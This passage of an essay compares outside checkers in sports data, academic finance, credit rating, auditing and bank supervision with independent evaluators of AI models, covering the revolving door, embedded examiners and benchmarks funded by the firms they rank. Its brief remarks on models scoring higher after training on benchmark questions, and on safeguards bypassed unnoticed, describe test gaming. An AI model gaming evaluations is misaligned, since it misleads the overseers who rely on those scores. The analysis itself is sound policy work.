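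Prospect-Stats covered hockey's junior leagues and the American Hockey League, one level below the NHL. Those leagues published some of their own statistics, but Prospect-Stats improved on them and added others, such as estimates of each player's ice time. It went offline when the Los Angeles Kings hired its founder, Hayden Speak. An earlier site for prospects, CHL Stats, had closed after the Florida Panthers hired its founder in 2016. At the end of 2019, the Times Colonist wrote that no other site had fully replaced Prospect-Stats. Open data makes a replacement possible, but junior hockey has a smaller audience than the NHL, which may be why nobody had volunteered to build one.

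Open data can also disappear. Strand writes that Major League Soccer, the top league in the United States and Canada, quietly deleted some of its detailed statistics from past years. In response, his site started its own database in 2025. The NHL could also delete data from its feed, although many people now have copies of the older seasons.

FBref had, however, already changed suppliers once without lasting harm. When it moved from StatsBomb to Opta in 2022, it had to drop a statistic called progressive carries, which counts runs with the ball towards the opponent's goal. Michael Caley, a soccer podcaster, helped the staff rebuild it from Opta's data, and Sports Reference (2023) announced its return for more than twenty competitions. Sports Reference had chosen that switch and had a new supplier ready, whereas in 2026 it had to delete Opta's data at once. Its help page, *Data Sources and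 Coverage*, used to list both Opta and Data Sports Group as suppliers and now lists only Data Sports Group. A site can therefore replace a lost licence if another company sells similar data at a price the site can afford.

Hockey's salary sites had neither an open feed nor a licence. NHL teams often kept players' contract details private, so the journalist Matthew Wuest gathered them for his site CapGeek, which even the teams used. He closed it in January 2015, while dying of cancer. Two other sites took over the work. General Fanager shut in October 2016 when the new Las Vegas team hired its founder, as Puck Prose's *Las Vegas Hockey Team Hires General Fanager Founder Tom Poraszka* (2016) reported. CapFriendly lasted until 2024, when the company that owns the Washington Capitals bought it to close it, according to *CapUnfriendly* (Octopus, 2024), an article in a local political magazine.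 A team that buys a site gets its records and can keep them from everyone else, including rival teams.

Outside evaluators of AI systems can lose their tools in the same ways. If everyone who built ExploitBench took jobs at AI companies, other researchers could still run the published tasks, just as Thomas and Ventura could still use the NHL's feed. An open-source licence would likewise let researchers keep using their copies of testing software. But they would also need access to a model. Access to the most capable models usually comes from the developer, which can withdraw it as Opta did. Researchers could test another company's model instead, but that would not tell them whether the first one was safe.

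## Academic finance: published trading signals and the funds that use them

In *What Useful Alphas?*, Chen and Welch (2026) count more than 200 measurable company traits that seemed to predict which stocks would do well, all published in finance journals between 1973 and 2016. Professors call these traits anomalies, predictors or signals. Hockey fans could lose a website overnight when its owner joined a team, whereas a finance paper stays in print after investment funds start using it, although the signal it describes may stop making money.

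One well-known signal is momentum, the tendency of stocks that have recently beaten others to keep doing so. To test it, researchers rank stocks by their recent returns, buy the top fifth and sell short the bottom fifth. Selling short means borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later, which makes money if the price falls. If the top fifth gains 1.5% in a month and the bottom fifth gains 0.9%, the "long-short" portfolio earns the difference, 0.6%.

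Such tests need decades of accurate prices. In 1960, University of Chicago professors James Lorie and Lawrence Fisher founded the Center for Research in Security Prices (CRSP) to assemble them. Their colleague Eugene Fama used its data in his work on efficient markets, according to the university's *Morningstar, Inc. agrees to acquire Center for Research in Security Prices*. In an efficient market, prices already reflect the available information, so investors shouldn't be able to beat the market reliably with public data. The signals are called "anomalies" because they appear to make this possible.

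Some of the researchers' students turned the findings into businesses. David Booth and Rex Sinquefield, who had both studied at Chicago, founded Dimensional Fund Advisors in 1981. Its first fund bought shares in small companies, which academics had found to earn higher returns than shares in large ones. Cliff Asness, who wrote his doctoral thesis under Fama, co-founded AQR Capital Management in 1998. AQR's strategies use momentum and also value, which means buying stocks that are cheap relative to measures such as the company's assets or earnings.

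### What happened to 97 signals after publication

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, rebuilt 97 signals from 80 studies and measured each one over three periods: the span of data the original study used, the time from the end of that data to that study's publication (56 months on average), and the time from publication to 2013.

The average long-short portfolio earned 0.582% a month in the first period, 0.402% in the second and 0.264% in the third. These averages combine signals with histories of very different lengths, so McLean and Pontiff also ran a regression that compares each signal with its own earlier record. By that measure, returns were 0.150 percentage points lower before publication and 0.337 points lower after it:

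0.150 ÷ 0.582 = 26%

0.337 ÷ 0.582 = 58%

A signal that earned 1.00% a month in the professor's data would therefore earn about 0.74% a month until publication and 0.42% a month afterwards.

The drop to 0.74% limits how much of the original result could have been luck. Researchers try many traits and journals prefer strong results, so some signals get published because they happened to work in the years studied. That kind of luck does not continue into new months, so if the whole 1.00% had been luck, the return would have fallen to about zero once the original data ended. It fell by only 0.26 points, and traders who had read a draft of the paper may have caused part of that. Luck therefore accounts for at most 26% of the original return, assuming that nothing else changed.

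McLean and Pontiff attribute the further fall of 0.32 percentage points, from 0.74% to 0.42%, to traders who learned of the signal from the paper. Luck can't explain this fall, because its effect should already have disappeared. When these traders buy the stocks the signal identifies, they push up prices and leave less profit for later buyers. Their true effect may be larger, since any who read the paper before publication would have contributed to the first drop too.

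Trading records fit this account. After publication, trading volume in the stocks concerned rose by about 19%. Short sellers also bet more heavily against the stocks that the signals marked as overpriced. The gap in short selling between those stocks and the ones the signals favoured grew from 0.14% of a company's shares to 0.46%. Signals that relied on stocks that are cheap and easy to trade had lower returns after publication than other signals, as one would expect if traders using the signals were reducing the returns.

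The Q Group, an investment industry association, and a university chair sponsored by the asset manager Amundi partly funded the study. But a fund that sells strategies based on published signals would hardly have wanted the study to find that those signals lose more than half their return.

### Other explanations for the decline

Jacobs and Müller (2018), in *Anomalies across the globe*, tested 241 trading signals in 39 countries and found a reliable decline in returns only in the United States, although traders elsewhere could read the same journals. The US declines were 38% before publication and 62% after it, similar to McLean and Pontiff's. In the other 38 markets, the average signal earned 0.37% to 0.48% a month during the original study period and 0.42% to 0.56% after publication, depending on how they combined the markets.

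Jacobs and Müller checked whether foreign stocks were too small or too unprofitable to attract traders. They limited the comparison to larger companies and to signals that had originally earned similar amounts in the United States and abroad. In one such comparison, returns fell by 76% to 82% in the United States and by 25% to 38% in other large markets. They suggest that barriers to investing across borders explain the remaining gap, but did not identify the barriers.

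Most of the patterns found in old American data also appeared years later in foreign markets such as Germany and Australia, which should not happen if they existed only by chance. Jacobs and Müller therefore think traders caused most of the American decline, including the part before publication.

A 2018 study by Linnainmaa and Roberts reached a different conclusion. It tested 36 signals based on company accounts and found that returns were about 60% lower both before and after the period covered by the original data. Traders in the earlier years could not have read the papers, so Linnainmaa and Roberts attributed the difference to luck. Estimates of how much luck contributed therefore range from very little to more than half, and may depend on the type of signal.

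Trading also became cheaper and faster over the same decades. Chen and Welch split about 200 signals by date, regardless of whether they had been published. The median signal earned 0.48% a month up to 2005 and 0.19% from 2006 on. Excluding the smallest companies, which large funds can't easily trade, it earned 0.07% in the later period, before trading costs. McLean and Pontiff had tried to rule out cheaper, faster trading as the explanation by comparing signals within the same month, so that anything affecting all of them would cancel out. They still found a 53% decline after publication.

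*Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann, 2022) reports a result that is harder to reconcile with the effect of publication. The researchers used a computer to generate 29,000 ratios from company accounts and kept those that had predicted returns in the same years as a published signal. After those years, the published signals kept 53% of their return and the computer's ratios kept 51%. If publication were the main cause of the decline, the published signals should have lost more. However, the computer's most successful ratios concerned the same themes as the journals, such as how much a company invests or how many shares it issues. Traders who followed the papers may therefore have reduced the ratios' returns as well.

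McLean and Pontiff's 32 points are best read as an estimate for the American market rather than a general effect of publication. *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* (2025) points out that a fall in returns does not by itself prove that traders crowded into the signal.

### Signals that nobody publishes

A fund that finds a profitable signal has good reason to keep it secret, and a professor who finds one could trade on it or sell it to a fund. If the best signals stay private, the public record overrepresents signals that have stopped working or never earned enough to be worth hiding. Journal readers would then think markets are harder to beat than they are.

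There is little direct evidence on whether professionals knew of trading signals before academics published them. Short sellers were betting against the "overpriced" stocks in McLean and Pontiff's data before the papers came out, which suggests that some did. But they may have picked those stocks by studying companies one at a time, without knowing of the signals. Jacobs and Müller mention in a footnote that academics might write up signals that traders already use, but they don't test the idea.

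The computer-generated ratios indirectly test whether researchers routinely held back their best signals. If they had, the unpublished signals in public accounting data might have been better than the published ones, but the two were about equally good. This is weak evidence against holding back, because a fund's most valuable signals may come from data that no professor has, such as card payment records. Chen and Welch exclude proprietary data from their conclusions for this reason. McLean and Pontiff also used only signals they could build from public data.

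Journals select in the opposite direction. They rarely publish a trait that failed to predict anything, so the public record looks too good. One attempt to correct for this, described below, made little difference, but nobody can make a similar correction for secret signals without knowing how many there are or what they earn.

### Open code and the replication dispute

Academics have kept it possible to check the published signals. Chen and Zimmermann (2020) released code for 319 company traits in *Open Source Cross-Sectional Asset Pricing*, along with notes on what each original paper had reported. They wrote the code from the papers' descriptions and ran it on the years of data those papers used.

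The usual test is the t-statistic, an average return divided by its uncertainty. Researchers generally treat a value above 1.96 as too large to be chance. The original papers had given clear evidence of a long-short return for 161 of the traits, and 158 of these (98%) passed the test again.

Public code also lets outsiders find mistakes. Chen and Zimmermann found an error in their own code that had kept an earlier version from reproducing one signal. In 2024 they fixed another error, which had let a signal use information that traders would not have had yet. The release notes, *Documentation for Open Source Cross-Sectional Asset Pricing Data* (Chen and Zimmermann, 2024), also explain that signals based on stock options stopped a year earlier than the rest because the commercial supplier, OptionMetrics, had revised its methods.

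The 98% seems to contradict Hou, Xue and Zhang (2020), who found in *Replicating Anomalies* that 65% of 452 anomalies failed the same test. They gave larger companies more weight so that tiny stocks could not drive the results. When they used a stricter threshold to account for the number of traits researchers had tried, 82% failed.

Chen and Zimmermann replied that the 452 signals were variations on 240 traits, and that the original papers had shown clear long-short returns for only 118 of those. In their own tests, 117 of the 118 passed, and the last narrowly missed with a t-statistic of 1.93. On this view, many of the signals counted as failures had not shown clear long-short returns in the original papers either.

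In *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023) traced the disagreement step by step. They started from the 35% of anomalies that had passed Hou and colleagues' test. With a longer period, additional signals and different rules for building the portfolios, the share rose to 55.6%. It rose to 61.3% when they left out signals that the original papers had not found significant.

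The next step, adjusting returns for market risk, took it to 82.4%. Hou and colleagues had tested plain returns, whereas Jensen and colleagues first subtracted the return an investor would expect for bearing that risk. For example, a portfolio that buys stocks that move less than the market and shorts more volatile ones may earn almost nothing, but in theory it should lose money when the market rises. Earning nothing is then better than expected, yet it would be a failure under Hou and colleagues' test.

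A standard correction for testing many signals lowered the share to 75.6%. Jensen and colleagues preferred a statistical model that assumes each signal is worthless until evidence accumulates, but also counts evidence for one signal as evidence for similar ones. With that model, the share returned to 82.4%. When they adjusted the model for journals' preference for strong results, the share fell only to 81.5%, or 79.8% under a more cautious assumption.

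Kelly and Pedersen disclose in the paper that they work for AQR as well as for universities. AQR sells strategies of the kind they were testing, so it benefits if investors believe that the signals are real. Their choices therefore deserve extra scrutiny, especially the switch from plain to risk-adjusted returns, which added 21 points. But they published their code and data, so a sceptic can reverse any step and check the effect on the results. Chen, who works at the US Federal Reserve Board, and Zimmermann, at the University of Cologne, had also found most of the original results sound.

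The two sides were partly answering different questions. The published signals did predict returns in the data the professors used, but for a manager of large-company stocks today, Hou and colleagues' pessimism is closer to the truth. Chen and Welch showed this with the open dataset. Even the best surviving signal's return fell from 0.66% a month to less than a tenth of that after they allowed for luck.

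### The sale of CRSP

Anyone can download Chen and Zimmermann's code and the returns of their portfolios for free, but rerunning the calculations from the start requires access to Wharton Research Data Services, a subscription service through which many universities get CRSP's stock records.

Morningstar, which sells investment research and data, now owns CRSP. It agreed to buy CRSP from the University of Chicago for $375 million (Goulart, *Morningstar to Acquire CRSP from University of Chicago for $375M*, September 23, 2025) and completed the purchase for $365 million, subject to customary adjustments (Morningstar, February 2, 2026). The purchase included the research database and CRSP's stock indexes, which funds holding more than $3 trillion use as benchmarks. The university explained that a growing share of CRSP's opportunities lay in commercial investment, outside the school's academic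 mission.

Researchers at Chicago's business school will have "years of continued access" under the agreement. Other customers, including many of the more than 600 subscribers to the research data, received a general commitment to a smooth transition. CRSP already charged for its data under the university, so the sale did not close an open database. The new owner hopes to reach more clients with the data, which gives it a reason to keep selling to academics.

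It does change who sets prices and terms. Morningstar's investment management business manages or advises on about $369 billion, so the company that supplies the records for checking investment strategies also earns money from such strategies. The university had a milder version of this conflict because it already sold indexes. If Morningstar raised its prices sharply, well-funded universities could probably still pay, while independent researchers would have to rely on portfolio returns calculated by others.

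### Profit and loss as a check

Publishing a test can change what it measures, in AI as in finance. Traders who act on a published signal reduce its profit, and models trained on benchmark questions can score higher without becoming more capable. Retesting is easier in finance because every month of trading produces new prices that no researcher could have seen in advance. McLean and Pontiff could retest 97 old signals by waiting for new prices, while an AI evaluator has to write new questions.

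Funds also find out whether their own secret signals work, since a bad one loses money. Their customers can't inspect the signals but do see the returns. Funds often advertise new products with a backtest, a calculation of what a strategy would have earned in the past. *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (2026) describes a tendency to launch products after unusually favourable conditions, so the backtest shows higher returns than investors should expect. Customers can eventually see the difference by comparing the backtest with live returns.

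It can take decades of returns to tell whether a signal still works. The average signal in McLean and Pontiff's study had a t-statistic of 3.55 over about 323 months. Because the t-statistic grows with the square root of the number of months, such a signal needs roughly 8 years to reach 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance. If its return falls by 58% and its monthly volatility stays the same, it needs about 46 years. Funds shorten the wait by combining many signals, but a manager can still collect fees for years on a strategy that no longer works.

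Safety claims lack even this slow check. A year without a known attack on GPT-6 Astra could mean that its safeguards work, that nobody capable has tried to get past them, or that someone succeeded unnoticed.

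## Credit raters, auditors and bank examiners: checkers who may be hired by those they check

Investors can judge a fund by its returns, but lenders need to judge a bond before they find out whether it defaults. The financial system therefore relies on professional checkers. Analysts at credit-rating agencies such as Moody's grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Auditors check companies' accounts, and bank examiners review banks' records and controls. Lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sue companies that mislead investors.

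Unlike baseball's public analysts, credit raters, auditors and bank examiners have a duty to look for faults. Many of them could also earn more by moving to the companies they check, or to those companies' law firms. Such moves are known as the revolving door, and AI evaluators might make them too if a developer hires them. Finance has much better data on whether the prospect of such a job changes a checker's work.

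### Two predictions

The usual fear is that a checker who hopes for a job will go easy on the company that might offer it. Barney Frank, the former congressman who co-sponsored the Dodd-Frank financial reform law of 2010, said that criticising a company and then hoping it would hire you "goes against what we know about human nature". Kempf (2019) quotes him in *The Job Rating Game* but also sets out the opposite prediction. If companies hire checkers for their expertise, an ambitious checker should work harder, because accurate work is the best way to get noticed.

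In a 2017 draft of the paper, Kempf put this into a small model. An investment bank can't observe a rating analyst's ability directly. It sees only how accurate her ratings turn out to be:

observed accuracy = ability × effort + chance

In the model, a bank hires every analyst whose accuracy passes some bar. An analyst works harder if the bank job would pay much more than her present one and if extra effort would noticeably raise her chance of getting it. Extra effort matters most when that chance is about even, because most effort is wasted when banks hire hardly anyone and unnecessary when they hire nearly everyone. In Kempf's data the chance was about 7% in any given period, well below even, so the model predicts that more openings at banks would make ratings more accurate. If banks mainly rewarded favours, more openings should make ratings worse.

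To tell the two predictions apart, a researcher needs to know where each checker went next, and needs a measure of accuracy that the checker could not influence and colleagues with equally hard cases for comparison. Clever people may be both more accurate and more employable, so it helps to follow the same checker as her job prospects change. A checker could also be strict with every company except the one she wants to join, and an average over all her work would hide this.

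### Credit-rating analysts

Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, studied analysts who left rating agencies to work at companies they had rated. They compared each analyst's ratings with those of benchmark agencies, before and after she might have started seeking a job at the company. If two agencies have always given a company the same grade, and only one raises it by a notch shortly before its analyst joins the company, that notch counts as inflation.

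They found that departing analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers but not those of other companies. An innocent reason, such as knowing a company well enough to see strengths that others had missed, is unlikely because market measures of the companies' credit quality indicated that the inflated ratings had become less informative.

Kempf studied securitised finance, in which banks bundle mortgages or other loans and sell investors a share of the repayments. She linked the careers of 245 Moody's analysts to 24,406 ratings from 2000 to 2009. About 27% of the analysts later joined a prestigious investment bank that sold such securities, and 13% joined one whose deals they had personally rated.

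A separate team at Moody's corrects ratings after their release, so Kempf measured each analyst's errors by the size of those corrections. She compared analysts who rated the same type of product at the same time. Those who were one standard deviation more accurate than average were 5.5 percentage points more likely to get a job at a prestigious bank, a 78% increase over the usual chance of about 7%. The result held when she measured accuracy by investors' eventual losses, which nobody at Moody's could adjust.

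Kempf then tested whether the prospect of a job made analysts work harder or whether banks picked the best analysts. She looked at how accuracy changed when banks' demand for staff shifted suddenly and, separately, when colleagues left who had started at Moody's in the same year but rated other kinds of securities. Both methods compare the same analyst at different times. When an analyst's chance of a bank job rose by one standard deviation, the analyst's accuracy improved by 38% to 44%.

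But Kempf also found signs of favouritism. An analyst who was optimistic about one bank's deals was more likely to get a job at that bank, though optimistic analysts were no more likely than others to get a bank job overall. According to ProMarket, a website on economics and regulation, the analysts' ratings of their future employers' securities got worse during their last year at Moody's.

Kempf compared Moody's analysts with one another, so her results would not reveal a bias they all shared. Even the most accurate analyst could have given ratings that were far too high. Inflated ratings of these same products contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. Kempf argues in her draft that job-seeking was probably not a major cause, and points to other problems, such as the fees that agencies collect from the companies whose securities they rate.

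Analysts may also affect ratings after they leave a rating agency. *Revolving Rating Analysts and Ratings of Mortgage-Backed and Asset-Backed Securities* (Jiang, Wang and Wang, 2018) used LinkedIn profiles to count how many former rating analysts worked for each company that issued such securities. The more a company employed, the more likely its new securities were to have inflated ratings. One possible reason is that former analysts know how an agency calculates its ratings and can help design a product that just qualifies for a high one. An AI tester who joins a developer brings similar knowledge of her old employer's tests.

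### SEC lawyers

deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounts between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the data, 196 were still at the SEC, 37 had left for other employers and the remaining 103 had joined private law firms. The *Journal of Accounting and Economics* published a later version, *The revolving door and the SEC’s enforcement outcomes*, in 2015.

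The researchers looked at how much money the SEC collected, whether its lawyers also referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether they charged the chief executive personally. They did not count wins, because 93% of the cases settled. Lawyers who later joined private firms obtained more money in cases that involved damages, but did not differ from their colleagues on the other two measures.

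The difference was clearer for lawyers who went to firms that often defend clients against the SEC. deHaan and colleagues ranked firms by how many such cases they had handled, and compared SEC lawyers who joined a firm at the 75th percentile with those who joined one at the median. The first group's SEC cases had 28% higher damages, and were 6.8% more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to include charges against the chief executive. The firms with the most reason to want lenient SEC lawyers had apparently hired tougher ones.

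However, among the lawyers who joined specialist firms, those based in Washington had weaker results on some measures, as did those whose new firms already employed many former SEC staff. Personal contacts at the SEC may matter more in such jobs than a record of tough cases.

The study also covers only cases the SEC filed. A lawyer who wanted to please a future employer could do more by never bringing a case, and the SEC does not release data on companies it investigated but didn't charge. The researchers therefore looked at cases with heavy media coverage, which would have been hard to drop. They found no sign of leniency there, but this is only indirect evidence about the cases the SEC never filed.

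According to *Revolving Regulators*, a report by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), the SEC's inspector general has found individual cases in which the revolving door seemed to help hold off enforcement, including matters involving the investment bank Bear Stearns and the Stanford Ponzi scheme. A few such cases could do great harm without changing the average for 336 lawyers.

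Harshness is also not the same as accuracy. Kempf's draft points out that nobody knows how harsh a regulator should be, whereas a credit rating eventually proves right or wrong. A lawyer who demanded excessive damages would look like a good enforcer in the data. In *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) judged the research on the SEC's revolving door inconclusive, which seems right on the question of whether the revolving door weakens the agency overall.

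Tough enforcement and job offers might also go together because people learn valuable skills while working for a regulator. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) found that more people joined bank regulators, and more left, during periods of intense enforcement. If banks were paying for leniency, one would expect them to hire regulators when enforcement was weak. The paper prefers a "regulatory schooling" explanation, in which people work for a regulator to learn rules that banks will later pay them to explain. Regulators would then have a reason to favour complicated rules.

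### Auditors who join their clients

An audit partner who becomes a client's finance chief no longer needs to impress the client, but her former colleagues must now audit her work. In *Former audit partners and abnormal accruals*, Menon and Williams (2004) looked for the effects of such moves in companies' accounts for 1998 and 1999.

Accruals are the part of a company's profit that it has not received or paid in cash. If it delivers $10 million of goods in December and the customer pays in March, the $10 million counts towards December's profit. Managers have some discretion over these entries, for example when they estimate how many customers will never pay. Menon and Williams used a standard model that predicts a company's normal accruals, mainly from its change in sales and the value of its property and equipment:

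abnormal accruals = actual accruals − predicted accruals

Menon and Williams found that companies with a former partner of their current auditor as an officer or director had larger abnormal accruals than other companies, whether measured by size in either direction or by net effect on reported profit. The difference remained after they controlled for other likely causes. The result does not prove that the former partners caused the larger accruals, because companies with aggressive accounting may prefer to hire them.

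Marshall Geiger, an accounting professor, reported a similar pattern in a December 2002 letter to the SEC (Geiger 2002). He and his co-authors had found larger discretionary accruals at companies that hired finance staff from their current audit firm than at companies that hired them elsewhere. He thought this supported restricting such hiring but told the SEC that he could not test whether a restriction would work.

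Later research did not always find harm. Naiker and Sharma reported in 2009 that companies had fewer weaknesses in their financial controls when former audit partners sat on their audit committees, which oversee the auditors for the board. This held even when the partner came from the company's current auditor. A finance chief prepares the accounts while a committee member questions them, so the same inside knowledge can help or harm depending on the job.

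### Why the results differ

Kempf's draft suggests that much of the disagreement comes from which job moves researchers count. Those who look only at checkers who had recently dealt with their future employer tend to find favouritism. Cornaggia and colleagues did this for credit analysts. Lourie (2019), in *The Revolving Door of Sell-Side Analysts*, did it for stock analysts and found that they issued biased profit forecasts, target prices and recommendations in their last year before joining a company they covered. Patent examiners, too, grant more patents to firms that later hire them. Researchers who count every move to the industry, as deHaan and colleagues did, tend to find better or tougher work.

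Both effects can occur in the same person. In an earlier version of the study, part of her 2016 doctoral thesis, Kempf found that securities from future employers made up less than 7% of those that the departing analysts had rated. Suppose an analyst rates 100 securities, 7 of them from the bank she will join. If ambition leads her to make 20% fewer errors on the other 93, and favouritism leads her to make 20% more on the 7, she still makes about 17% fewer errors in total:

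(0.93 × 0.8) + (0.07 × 1.2) = 0.83

Investors who buy many different bonds gain from her ambition, while those who buy only her future employer's bonds lose.

This arithmetic is less favourable for AI evaluation, where a few frontier developers are both the main subjects of the tests and the most attractive employers. In the example, the improvement and the favouritism would cancel out if half of the analyst's work concerned her future employer, and an evaluator embedded in one developer spends all her time on a possible employer.

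The incentive to be accurate also depends on somebody finding out who was accurate. At Moody's, later corrections and investors' losses revealed how accurate thousands of ratings had been. Mistaken judgements that an AI model is safe can go unnoticed, so they may not hurt an evaluator's chances of a job with a developer. Serious flaws are easy to verify, so an evaluator could still impress developers by finding them. The prospect of a job may therefore encourage evaluators to look for flaws more than it encourages them to be careful when judging a model safe.

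### Cooling-off periods and look-back reviews

Congress has responded to the revolving door mainly with waiting periods. Section 206 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, bars an accounting firm from auditing a company if the company's chief executive, finance chief, controller or chief accounting officer worked for the firm and took part in auditing the company during the year before the audit begins. An auditor can change jobs at any time, but a company that hires her into one of these posts too soon may have to find a new audit firm, which is expensive enough to make it wait.

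In 2004, Congress barred senior examiners with broad, continuing responsibility for a bank from accepting pay from it for a year after leaving the government. The law covers examiners who held that role for at least two of their last twelve months in government. Congress passed it after learning that the examiner in charge of Riggs Bank, which had hidden accounts for the Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet, had gone to work for the bank. Violators risk a fine and a ban from the banking industry. A specialist who examined only one part of a bank's business can usually join it at once.

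The SEC's rule for its senior officials is weaker. Robert Khuzami, a former head of enforcement, joined the law firm Kirkland & Ellis and for one year could not personally appear before the SEC for the firm's clients. POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* notes that he could still advise the firm and its clients behind the scenes. Khuzami cited academic research on SEC lawyers' careers in his defence. POGO replied that such research might not be able to measure the subtler effects.

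Dodd-Frank does not require credit rating analysts to wait before joining a company they helped to rate. The New Republic's *Why Credit Rating Agencies Go Easy* explains that the agency must report such a move to the SEC and conduct a look-back review of the ratings the analyst worked on in the year before, correcting any that the conflict of interest affected. The review can fix a biased rating without keeping the analyst from a better job, but the agency reviews itself and may not want to announce that its ratings were wrong.

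There is little evidence that any of these rules reduced bias. Geiger wrote before section 206 took effect, and Kempf ended her data in 2009 to avoid Dodd-Frank's influence. The disclosure rule had the clear benefit of making the moves public, which let outsiders check what only the agencies could check before. Cornaggia and colleagues used these disclosures to find the inflated ratings.

Kempf's results also suggest that waiting periods can be too broad. If no analyst could ever join an investment bank, analysts would lose a strong reason to do accurate work, unless the agency paid them for accuracy instead. She argues that banning analysts only from joining companies they have recently rated would do less damage. Such a ban would not have affected about half of the analysts in her sample who went to prestigious banks, because they had never personally rated the bank's deals. The law on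 senior bank examiners is similarly narrow.

The same design would suit AI evaluation less well, because testers have few frontier developers to work with and few other employers to choose from. Even the narrow rule would keep a tester who had recently worked with all of those developers out of most of the jobs she was qualified for. A look-back review would avoid this by having a colleague rerun the last tests of anyone who left for a developer, provided that the testing organization still had access to the model.

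### Examiners stationed inside banks

A checker can become too friendly with a company while still checking it, a problem that waiting periods for people who leave don't address. Banking regulators know this problem well because they station teams of examiners at the largest banks for years. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, cited these teams as a precedent when he committed Anthropic, the AI developer he runs, to hosting outside evaluators with access like an employee's.

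The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, part of the US central bank, supervises many of Wall Street's largest banks. It hired quickly after the 2008 crisis. The *FRB New York Operations Review Internal Team Scope Memorandum* (2009) records an 18.2% increase in its supervision staff, the equivalent of about 97 people. Many of the new hires came from the industry and knew it well, but the memorandum warned that they could take time to learn to think like supervisors.

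The same year, William Dudley, the New York Fed's president, asked David Beim, a Columbia finance professor, to find out why its examiners had missed the problems that led to the crisis. PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014) recounts that Beim received unlimited access on condition that his results stay secret. He interviewed dozens of employees and concluded that the biggest obstacle was the New York Fed's culture, which had become too deferential to the banks. Examiners were afraid to contradict their bosses, who often watered down findings until everyone could agree on them.

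Beim did not blame this mainly on people who wanted jobs at the banks. An examiner who never intends to leave can still become reluctant to challenge a bank if she depends on its staff for information every day and her own manager wants to keep relations pleasant. One supervisor told Beim that he had seen "the capture set in" within three weeks of starting work. The public learned of the report only in 2011, when the government commission investigating the financial crisis released it.

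Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who joined the New York Fed in late 2011, said that little had changed. She examined the investment bank Goldman Sachs for legal and compliance problems and concluded that it had no company-wide policy on conflicts of interest that met the Fed's guidance. She said her superiors pressed her to change this finding and that the New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012 because she refused.

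She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations. The news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published parts of them in September 2014. In one conversation, the Fed's senior official at Goldman described a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander as "legal but shady". The examiners questioned Goldman about the deal, but it went ahead.

The New York Fed categorically rejected her allegations about its supervision and said it had dismissed her only for poor performance. Goldman said it had long had policies for dealing with conflicts. Segarra sued, and a federal judge dismissed the case in 2014 because the whistleblower law she relied on did not cover her complaint. An appeals court upheld the decision the following year. Neither court decided whether she was right about Goldman's policy.

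Segarra's description of timid colleagues and managers who preferred consensus closely matches what dozens of employees had told Beim more than two years earlier, in a review the New York Fed itself had requested. Her account is therefore hard to dismiss as one employee's grievance, even though she had an interest in her own version, journalists chose which recordings to broadcast, and her superiors may have had good reasons to disagree with her about Goldman.

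### What bank examiners have that private evaluators lack

The New York Fed's examiners were deferential even though the law lets them demand a bank's records and lets the Fed order the bank to stop a practice, fine it or remove its executives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* and a newsletter about the article, Karpf (2026) criticised Amodei's comparison with banking, arguing that bank regulators have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up. An evaluator inside an AI company can report a problem but can't order the company to fix it.

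A large bank also can't refuse an examination, choose a friendlier team or dismiss the examiners after a bad report. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR, the nonprofit Amodei named as a possible evaluator, has no authority over Anthropic that the company couldn't take away. Doing so would bring Anthropic bad publicity, but the company could decide to accept that.

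The Fed pays its examiners' salaries. Since Dodd-Frank, the largest banks have had to help pay for their supervision, but a bank that dislikes a finding can't withhold the money. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluators, and no standard for what they should see or how they should report it.

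Private evaluators may serve outsiders better than bank examiners in one respect, by publishing their findings. Examiners' findings are confidential by law, so a bank's customers and investors can't read them or check whether the examiners did their job. The public saw Beim's report only because a government commission released it, and learned of the argument over Goldman's policy only through secret recordings. Anthropic promises in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. If METR does, other researchers could question its reasoning, although they won't have seen the internal evidence behind it.

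## FrontierMath and Chatbot Arena: public benchmarks tied to the companies they rank

Two of the best-known public benchmarks in 2025 had closer ties to the companies whose models they ranked than most readers of the scores knew. They were FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers. Public benchmarks ought to require less trust than an examiner working inside a company, because many models take the same test and anyone can see the scores.

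Neither benchmark measures danger directly, but developers choose safeguards partly according to what a model can do. Astra's cyberattack scores, for example, helped put it in OpenAI's "Critical" category. General benchmarks also show how fast models are improving. In simulations, Epoch AI, the nonprofit that runs FrontierMath, could detect a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months by combining scores from many benchmarks. An inflated score could make progress appear to speed up when it hasn't, or make the next real improvement look smaller than it is.

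### What OpenAI owned and what the mathematicians knew

Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems, which typically take a specialist several hours to solve. The answers are often whole numbers or formulas that software can check. Contributors signed nondisclosure agreements and were told not to email about the problems or type them into online editors. Most outsiders took this secrecy to mean that no AI company would see the problems.

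According to The Decoder, OpenAI announced on December 20 that its new model o3 had scored 25.2% on FrontierMath, up from the previous record of 2.0%. Epoch then revised its paper, thanking OpenAI for its support in creating the benchmark. The four earlier versions had not mentioned the company, as a contractor on the project pointed out in a January 2025 post on the discussion site LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*.

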